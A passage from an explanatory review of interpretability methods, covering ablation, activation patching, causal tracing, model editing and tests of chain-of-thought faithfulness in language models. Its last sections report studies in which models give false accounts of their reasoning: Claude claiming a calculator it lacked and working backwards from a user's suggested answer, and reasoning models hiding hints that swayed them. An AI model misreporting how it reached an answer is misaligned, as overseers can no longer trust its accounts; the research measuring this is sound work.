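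Three units have three pairwise interactions and one that involves all three. GPT-2's 144 heads have far too many interactions to test.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a set S of components that the researcher already knows to be important. Their method, which they published in July 2026, looks for components that matter more once S is gone. For every other component u, it has three steps:

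1. Ablate u in the intact model and record the change in the logits, d(u).
2. Ablate S, then ablate u as well, and record the further change that u causes, d(u | S).
3. Calculate score(u) = E(d(u | S)) − E(d(u)).

Here E measures the size of a change v in the logits:

E(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. The researchers then average E over the prompts. Changes to likely tokens count most, and adding the same number to every logit counts for nothing because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

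If S contains the components s and t, then

d(u | S) = d(u) + I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

where each I is an interaction. Comparing d(u | S) with d(u) therefore captures every interaction between u and the removed set at once. It doesn't show which interaction is responsible, and interactions in opposite directions can cancel.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In the two-path example, h2 and h3 both have an activation of 1 when A and B are both 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, and a small change to either has no effect because s is well above the cap. Any score based on a unit's own activation, gradient and ablation effect is therefore the same for h2 and h3. But once h1 is removed, removing h2 lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing h3 still has no effect.

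Their proof uses a similar construction:

logits = other contributions + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

In the formula, q is 1 while the main components are present and 0 after their removal, b is the backup's activation, and w is the change the main components make to the logits. The backup has no influence until q is 0, when it supplies exactly the change that is missing. An irrelevant unit with the same activation as the backup doesn't appear in the formula.

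On the name task, S contained the three main name movers, and the other 141 heads were candidates. The method ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best attribution method on the intact network reached 0.665, and E(d(u | S)) without the subtraction reached 0.758. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed. The original ranking still placed only four of the eight backups in its top eight and six in its top 20.

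The figure of 0.665 understates what can be learned from the intact network. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the main name movers gave an AUROC of 0.93 without any ablation. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only scores based on one unit at a time.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads they had selected contribute to the repair. After removing the main name movers, they held the selected heads at their original outputs so that they couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight known backups were held fixed and 0.27 when random heads were. This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the repair and that heads other than the known backups are involved.

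The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. The method's scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers removed four heads of the kind that helps a model complete "Aunt" with "Sally", along with ten heads selected by their method. This always did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.70. But an attribution method that used only the intact model did about as well, with a factor of 6.86.

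### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu offered a different explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026). They argue that components that seem to compensate already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition.

In one study, four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In every model, a core of one or two neurons had a large effect on the verdict. Giving these neurons the activations they had on the partner statement reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 53% to 57%.

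They then varied the core's activation continuously. If a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ · (a − a′)/2

λ sets how far the intervention changes the neuron's activation. At λ = 1 the activation is unchanged, at 0 it is halfway between its values for the two statements, and at −1 it equals its value for the other statement.

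Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, but a dose of 1.5 on the false statement, which strengthens it. Mean and resample ablation also give doses that vary from prompt to prompt. The choice of replacement value therefore affects how much compensation a researcher sees.

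At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component r contributed to the right answer. They did this by replacing its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where the core received the same dose. They found that the contribution approximately follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

The slope γ measures how strongly r depends on the core's signal, and "own" is the value of r when λ is 0. For one neuron in Qwen2.5 7B, r = −1.78 − 1.16λ on true statements. The neuron lowers the right answer's margin by 2.94 in the intact model (λ = 1), by 1.78 when the core is neutral (λ = 0), and by 0.62 when the core's signal is fully reversed (λ = −1). Researchers running an ablation study would count the smaller reduction as repair.

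The researchers tested 81 directions that the core could influence, mostly individual neurons. They chose these directions because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which have a negative slope, and 16 were relays, which weaken along with the core. How the researchers chose the directions may have affected this ratio. The other 13 may also be coupled to the core, but the data were too imprecise to tell.

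To test the law, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the results at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But the predicted doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve might do well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, so the relationship is close to linear but measurably curved.

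The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Responses usually level off outside that range, and ordinary ablations often produce doses outside it. In GPT-2, replacing head 9.6 with its mean gave a dose outside the range for 40% of the sentence pairs.

A component can have a negative slope and still support the right answer in the intact model. One of the counterweights in Mistral 7B follows the line 0.25 − 0.05λ, so it supports the right answer at every dose in the valid range, and slightly more as the core weakens.

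### Recruited backups or existing counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on the GPT-2 name circuit. They replaced, in steps, the activations of heads 9.6 and 9.9 with those from the same sentence with the two names swapped. Of the ten circuit heads in the next two layers, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, which lowers the logits of names, had a slope seven times as steep as any other.

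The two accounts seem to conflict over head 10.6, one of the known backups. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when they deleted the three main name movers. But its response was flat when Ahmad and colleagues swapped the activations of 9.6 and 9.9. The third name mover, 10.0, can't explain the difference, because it is in the same layer as 10.6 and heads in the same layer don't receive one another's outputs.

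One possible explanation is that a swapped head still supplies a name, though the wrong one, while a deleted head supplies nothing. A backup that responds to a missing name would react only to the deletion. However, the studies also measured different effects: the figures of 0.07 and 0.21 are direct effects, while the dose study measured total effects. The flat result is also uncertain, because all ten heads had reliable slopes when the contributions were calculated differently.

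Some of Gong and colleagues' own data favour a gradual response. They scaled down the main name movers from full strength to zero in steps of a quarter, and at each step measured how much further the logit difference fell when they also removed a backup. The average drop was 0.047 at full strength, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. These nearly equal increases look more like a backup effect that grows steadily as the name movers weaken than one that switches on at a threshold. But the figures are averages over eight heads and many sentences, and a set of switches with different thresholds could produce the same pattern.

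A straight line wouldn't by itself distinguish a backup from a counterweight. In Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup contributes (1 − q) · b, which is zero in the intact network but still rises in a straight line as q falls. The two-path example contains both a backup and a counterweight. The activation of h2 never changes, but h2 is a backup because removing it matters only once h1 has weakened. The cap unit is a counterweight because it opposes the signal from the start. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from describing different parts of the same mechanism.

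Researchers still disagree about whether heads like 10.6 respond to any weakening of the main name movers or only to a large loss. To find out, they could move the activations of 9.6 and 9.9 in small steps on the same sentences, towards zero in one series and towards the values from the name-swapped sentence in another. They would need to record each backup's direct and total effects separately for every sentence. They would also need to keep the final rescaling fixed and hold the other late heads at their original outputs, so that they don't mistake a change in 10.7 for a response in a later backup.

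If the backups respond in constant proportion to the loss of the name movers' signal, reducing that signal by 5% should produce about a twentieth of the response to removing it completely. If the backups switch on only after a large loss, their contributions should stay flat at first and then rise sharply. A sharp rise when the signal is gradually reduced to zero, but a straight line when it is gradually swapped for another, would mean that deletion activates the backups in a way that swapping does not.

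## Swapping activations between two inputs

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. The researcher chooses two inputs that differ in one respect and copies an activation from one run into the other, so only information about the difference changes. The procedure takes three runs:

1. **Clean run:** give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** give it a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record its logits.
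3. **Patched run:** repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one component's activation with the value from the clean run and let the later components recompute.

If LD is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", then

recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. Recovery is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result.

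The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and other prompts. Swapping with an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language, while swapping with "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark. A component that makes the model expect a place name would not show up in the Louvre experiment, because it does the same thing for both prompts.

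### Copying in both directions

Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one tests sufficiency, and copying the other way tests necessity.

In the two-path example, let A = 1 be the clean input and A = 0 the corrupted one. Copying h1 from the clean run into the corrupted run makes s equal to 1, which fully restores the clean output of 1. Copying h1 from the corrupted run into the clean run leaves s equal to 1, so the output doesn't change. The same is true of h2, so either path is sufficient to produce an output of 1 and neither is necessary.

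The pattern reverses if the network needs both paths. Replace the output min(1, s) with ReLU(s − 1). The intact network still outputs A, since s is 2 when A is 1 and 0 when A is 0. But either copy makes s equal to 1, and ReLU(1 − 1) = 0:

| Output rule | h1 copied from A = 1 into A = 0 | h1 copied from A = 0 into A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| min(1, s): one path is enough | Output rises from 0 to 1 | Output stays at 1 |
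| ReLU(s − 1): both paths needed | Output stays at 0 | Output falls from 1 to 0 |

No change to the inputs could tell these two networks apart, but patching in both directions does.

Restoring one component's activation can bring back the behaviour even if other components did most of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", because the saved value already reflects what the head did. Restoring only the head's output fails if "Peace" is still corrupted. Researchers use path patching to find out which component feeds which. It changes what one component receives from another and leaves its other inputs alone.

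### Corrupting the prompt

Researchers usually corrupt a prompt either by replacing its key words with similar ones or by adding random noise to the numbers that represent those words. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that this choice can change which layers look important. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL and restored the MLPs' activations at the last token of the subject, five layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared when they replaced the words. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacing words gave the sharper result.

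Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model out of distribution, and the GPT-2 name circuit offers some evidence for this. On unaltered sentences, the name-moving heads give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Replacing the repeated name with the other one makes the heads attend to the new answer in the same way, but adding noise makes them split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda then restored the activations of the earlier heads that direct this attention. Recovery was 1.04 after the replacement but only 0.49 after noise, so a researcher who used noise would have greatly underestimated the importance of those heads.

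The results also depend on which words the researcher corrupts. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the repeated name, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence. The second change alters the names that these heads copy.

Restoring several layers at once can exaggerate how localised an effect is. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers may have an effect together that none has alone, so a peak for a window isn't evidence about its middle layer.

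### Choosing a measure

Some studies measure changes in the right answer's probability instead of the logit difference, which can hide components that work against the right answer. In the name task, head 11.10 works against the right name. The right name's average probability in the corrupted run was already only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The head's effect on the probability was −0.022, which didn't reach Zhang and Nanda's threshold of two standard deviations from the mean, but its effect on the logit difference did.

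Measuring effects in probabilities also distorts their size. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

They prefer the logit difference but warn that damage to the model can look like recovery on this measure. Suppose a patch disrupts the model so badly that "Paris" and "Rome" get equal logits. In the example above, LD rises from −4 to 0 and recovery is 0.5, although the patch may have supplied no information about Paris. Checking the two logits separately would show whether the "Paris" logit rose or the "Rome" logit fell.

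### Causal tracing

The best-known use of patching is a search for where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual prompts, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to the subject of each prompt, then restored activations from the run without noise. They called this method causal tracing.

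The noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there.

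In a further test, the researchers restored an early layer while holding the MLPs at the subject's last token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the layer no longer had an effect, but it still had one when they held the attention outputs instead. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

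They tested this by changing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP's down-projection matrix W as a lookup table. The activations that the subject produces inside the MLP are the key k, and the output Wk is what the table returns. The researchers search for an output v that makes the model give a new answer, then set

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

The edited table returns W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. u is chosen so that the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

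In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, each of which edited one false fact into the model, the edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, the true answer had the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying he had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor.

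On average, edits to the middle layers generalised best, and tracing had also found the largest effects there. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that those layers store the facts.

### The best layer to edit

Tracing and editing results can match on average even if tracing gives no information about where to edit a particular fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared them for 652 individual facts in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work better on facts with a strong tracing effect at the edited layer.

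At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This can't be the whole explanation, because tracing also predicted little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing and editing success was strongest when they edited the model to give the right answer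 despite noise on the subject, the same condition as in causal tracing.

These results undermine the use of causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They also show that a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact. In the two-path example, changing h3's outgoing weight from 0 to 1 makes the output 1 when A is 0 and B is 1, so the edit works even though h3 had no effect on the output before.

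Causal tracing still provides evidence about where the model carries information about the subject during a run, because restoring the activations did bring back the right answers. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit to one layer may outweigh what several others contribute. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

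### Scoring a proposed algorithm

Patching can also test a complete hypothesis about how a network reaches its output. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple algorithm and matches each intermediate variable to some of the network's activations. If the match is right, swapping a variable's matched activations between two inputs should change the network's output exactly as swapping the variable's value changes the algorithm's output.

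The score for this test is interchange-intervention accuracy ("interchange intervention" is another name for activation patching). Take a base input b and a source input s. Run the network on b with the activations h it had on s, run the algorithm on b with the variable V it had on s, and compare the outputs:

accuracy = share of pairs (b, s) where network(b, h from s) = algorithm(b, V from s)

For the two-path example, suppose the algorithm is "set V to A, then output V". The four possible inputs make 16 ordered pairs.

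| Units matched to V | Network's output after the swap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | A of the source | 100% |
| h1 | 1 if A is 1 in either input | 75% |
| h3 | A of the base | 50% |

h3 scores as high as 50% only because A is the same in half the pairs, and in those pairs the swap should change nothing. If the test used only pairs with different values of A, h1 would score 50% and h3 would score zero. A score therefore means little unless we know how the researchers chose the pairs.

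*Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if the base and source inputs are always the same, the score is ordinary accuracy. Using different inputs makes the test stricter. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that gets a logic problem right on all four possible inputs. These inputs form 16 base-source pairs, and the proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, so there are 32 possible swaps. Six gave the wrong output, so the score was 26/32 = 81.25%.

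A variable may correspond to a direction across many units rather than to particular units. To find such directions, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search. This method rotates the space of activations, swaps the inputs' values along some of the new axes, and adjusts the rotation until as many outputs as possible match the algorithm's. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to the language model Alpaca. The search uses only a rotation because a flexible enough mapping could make almost any algorithm fit. But even this simple search can find directions that the network doesn't normally use.

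### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with a network that has one input, x, and three hidden units. The weights into the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the weights out of them are (0, 2, 1), so the hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and the output is

0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

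To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher moves the activations h to

h′ = h + ((h_source − h) · v) v

Suppose we run the network on x = 1, which gives activations (1, 0, 1), and take the source activations (3, 0, 3) from a run on x = 3. A successful patch should change the output from 1 to 3.

| Direction | Activations after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
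| (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Patching the first or second unit alone doesn't change the output, but patching a direction that combines them changes it as much as patching the third unit does. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and this difference moves the activations along the combined direction, which also changes the second unit from 0 to 1. An experimenter who saw only the output might conclude that the network passes x through the first two units.

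Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. In the name task, the model has to keep track of whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. They used distributed alignment search to look for this information in the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit difference, where more than 100% means that the model on average came to favour the wrong name:

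| Patch | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the later weights are the ones the name movers use to decide where to attend. Removing the part of the MLP direction that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model choose the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, so the search doesn't always give misleading results.

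The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction that worked even better. This is their best evidence, because random weights contain no learned information about names. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which every update at a token passes through, and checking a direction's role by other means.

The illusion may also explain why ROME works in so many layers. In the middle and later layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by changing activations along one direction. Almost all the effect depended on a part of that direction that later weights map to zero. An edit can therefore activate a dormant pathway in an MLP even if the MLP doesn't store the fact.

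### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They regard these directions as real features of how networks represent information, and argue that the test for illusions can reject a correct explanation.

Their example is the third unit in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues accept as the true pathway. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The output weights cancel the first part, since 2 · (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching with only the second part raises the output from 1 to only 1.4 instead of 3, or 20% of the full effect, so the test would classify the true pathway as illusory.

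The 20% figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, gives the patch its full effect. But rescaling also gives the misleading direction its full effect, and without rescaling that direction keeps 40%, more than the true one, so neither version of the test identifies the true pathway in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

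Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas alignment search on Alpaca had reached about 85% even on unfamiliar kinds of input. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, as when the right answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example is less relevant to GPT-2, which strongly favours the right name before the patch. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that removes half the difference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

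The criticism is stronger for a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions for factual recall. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model repeat the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two groups' measurements largely agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name position, accuracy was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The remaining disagreement is partly about which units an explanation should use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of their small network makes the misleading direction look like the true pathway and the true one look like a combination. They still prefer explanations that treat heads and MLPs as separate units, because these components seem to do different jobs. This preference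 is reasonable, but patching alone can't justify it.

### Activations the network never produces

In the small network, the misleading patch sets the second unit to 1, although no input does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem is much more general. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a disc of radius r around zero, so (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural. Copying the first unit's value from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41r from the centre. With enough swaps, the same method produces activations outside almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the units.

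Swapping activations also produces states that no input can cause in the two-path example. The pair (h1, h2) is naturally (0, 0) or (1, 1), but copying h1 between inputs produces (1, 0) or (0, 1). The swap correctly shows that either path is sufficient, but only by putting the network in one of these unnatural states.

Grant and colleagues tested three methods of changing activations in language models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by alignment search. All three shifted activations away from their natural distribution, even when the model's behaviour changed as intended.

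Such a shift is harmless to a claim about the output if it has no effect on later layers, as with any change to h3. It can be harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use. The model may then give the expected answer for a different reason, or change in ways the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to alignment search to keep swapped activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the shift without lowering accuracy. They describe the penalty as a first step, since staying closer to natural activations doesn't guarantee that the model uses its normal pathway.

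Some recent studies check directly for unnatural activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patched activations in Gemma 3 to find where the model prepares its statement of confidence. Patching one token position at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the confidence, while patching the next position recovered −1.4%. The activations departed from the clean ones by similar, very small amounts at both positions, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the difference. The patch might still have activated a dormant pathway at the first position.

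The study measured similarity by the angle between activations and by their relative size. Natural activations from different trials already had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 in 95% of comparisons, so a small shift in an unusual direction could easily go unnoticed. Comparing the activation along each direction with its natural range would be more sensitive. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, this would expose the misleading patch, since the second unit is 0 on every input.

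## Testing the steps of a language model's reasoning

A language model can reason in its activations, combining facts to produce a single token. It can also write out steps as text and use that text as input when it answers. Researchers test the first kind of reasoning by changing activations. They can read the second kind, but they still have to test whether the answer depends on the text and whether the text describes how the model reached that answer.

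### From Dallas to Austin

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues investigated which of the two happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

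They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs. It is built from 30 million features like those of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers traced how the active features influenced one another and the answer, then grouped related features by hand. In the resulting graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained direct links from Dallas to Austin.

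Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it on Claude itself in two ways:

1. **Suppression:** They pushed a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital.
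2. **Replacement:** They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento".

Replacing the represented state gives better evidence than damaging it. Almost any damage might stop a model from answering "Austin", but random damage would hardly ever produce the capital of the state that the researchers had inserted. The experiment shows that changing the represented state is enough to change the capital Claude names, but not that Claude needs this step to answer "Austin", since the direct route might be enough.

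Arora and colleagues studied 50 questions of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the steps in Claude's graph. They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the top answer for every group except the one for the word "state", and suppressing the Texas group produced the capitals of other states.

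One neuron that promotes capitals had a similar role across the 50 questions. In most cases, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", by varying the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value.

Two models from different companies therefore seem to use an intermediate step that a person would recognise, but this example is unusually favourable. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of the model's computation. The graphs contain error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why the model moved one piece of information and not another. Using neurons avoids the error terms but not the problem with attention, and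 the 23 neurons leave out most of the 257.

### Comparing the text with the computation

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning models are language models that developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can carry intermediate results.

Lindsey and colleagues compared what Claude wrote with what their graphs showed. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it found the square root of 64, as its text implied. Claude still calculated the root correctly when the user suggested a different final answer.

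Claude needed the cosine of 23,423 to solve a problem but could not calculate it directly. In one response, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. In another, the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed it dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or the division moved Claude's response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's written working changed to match.

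This is good evidence that Claude derived the supposed calculation from the answer. But the researchers had a clear idea of what to look for, and they couldn't explain why Claude used the suggestion. Most studies of written reasoning edit the text instead of working with the activations.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced several of the standard tests. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

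1. **Cut the text short** after each sentence and ask for the answer.
2. **Insert a mistake** into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
3. **Paraphrase** the beginning and let the model continue.
4. **Replace the text** with a row of dots.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. This wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

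For the first two tests, the researchers calculated a score from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of answers that differ from the original, averaged over all the places where they cut or corrupted the text. Four of the eight tasks show the range:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score after cuts | Score after mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
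| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Completing a passage | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy science questions | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model's answers to the algebra problems often depended on the reasoning text, but on the easy science questions it nearly always gave the same answer without the text. On the logic questions, the text influenced answers without making them more accurate.

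Rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning wasn't due simply to the extra computation from more tokens. Paraphrasing made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Both results come from a 2023 model and may not hold for models since trained to reason at length.

If an edit doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used the edited text. It may also have detected the mistake and corrected it, sometimes without stating the correction, or worked out the answer again from the question. The two-path example is ambiguous in the same way if h1 is a result in the text and h2 is the same result computed in the activations, because removing h1 leaves the output unchanged.

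If the edit does change the answer, the text influenced it, but the text may still misdescribe the computation. In the example of Claude's false cosine, changing 0.8 to 0.6 in the text would probably change the final answer from 4 to 3, because the next step multiplies by 5. The text would pass the test for influence even though it gives a false account of where 0.8 came from. Conversely, Lanham and colleagues point out that a model could settle on an answer early and still describe its reasons accurately.

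Tests that remove reasoning steps need a random baseline, as tests on input words do. Basu and Chakraborty found that a common measure with no such baseline disagreed with their own measure on 44% of 120 combinations of model, task and type of score, mainly because removing random text often did as much damage as removing the reasoning steps.

### Planting a hint

Another way to check whether the text describes the real reasons is to add a reason and see whether the text mentions it. The test has four steps:

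1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

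*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces hint tests to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a bias in the prompt could sway models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied hint tests to two reasoning models and found disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation.

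In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 had a disclosure rate of 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge defined disclosure more broadly, and that the model may have changed. A disclosure rate depends so much on the test that it is a poor measure of a model's general honesty.

Scoring the same responses with a different method can reverse the ranking of hints. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method counted any response with a matching phrase, such as one about what a professor believes, and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

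| Hint | Main judge | Phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

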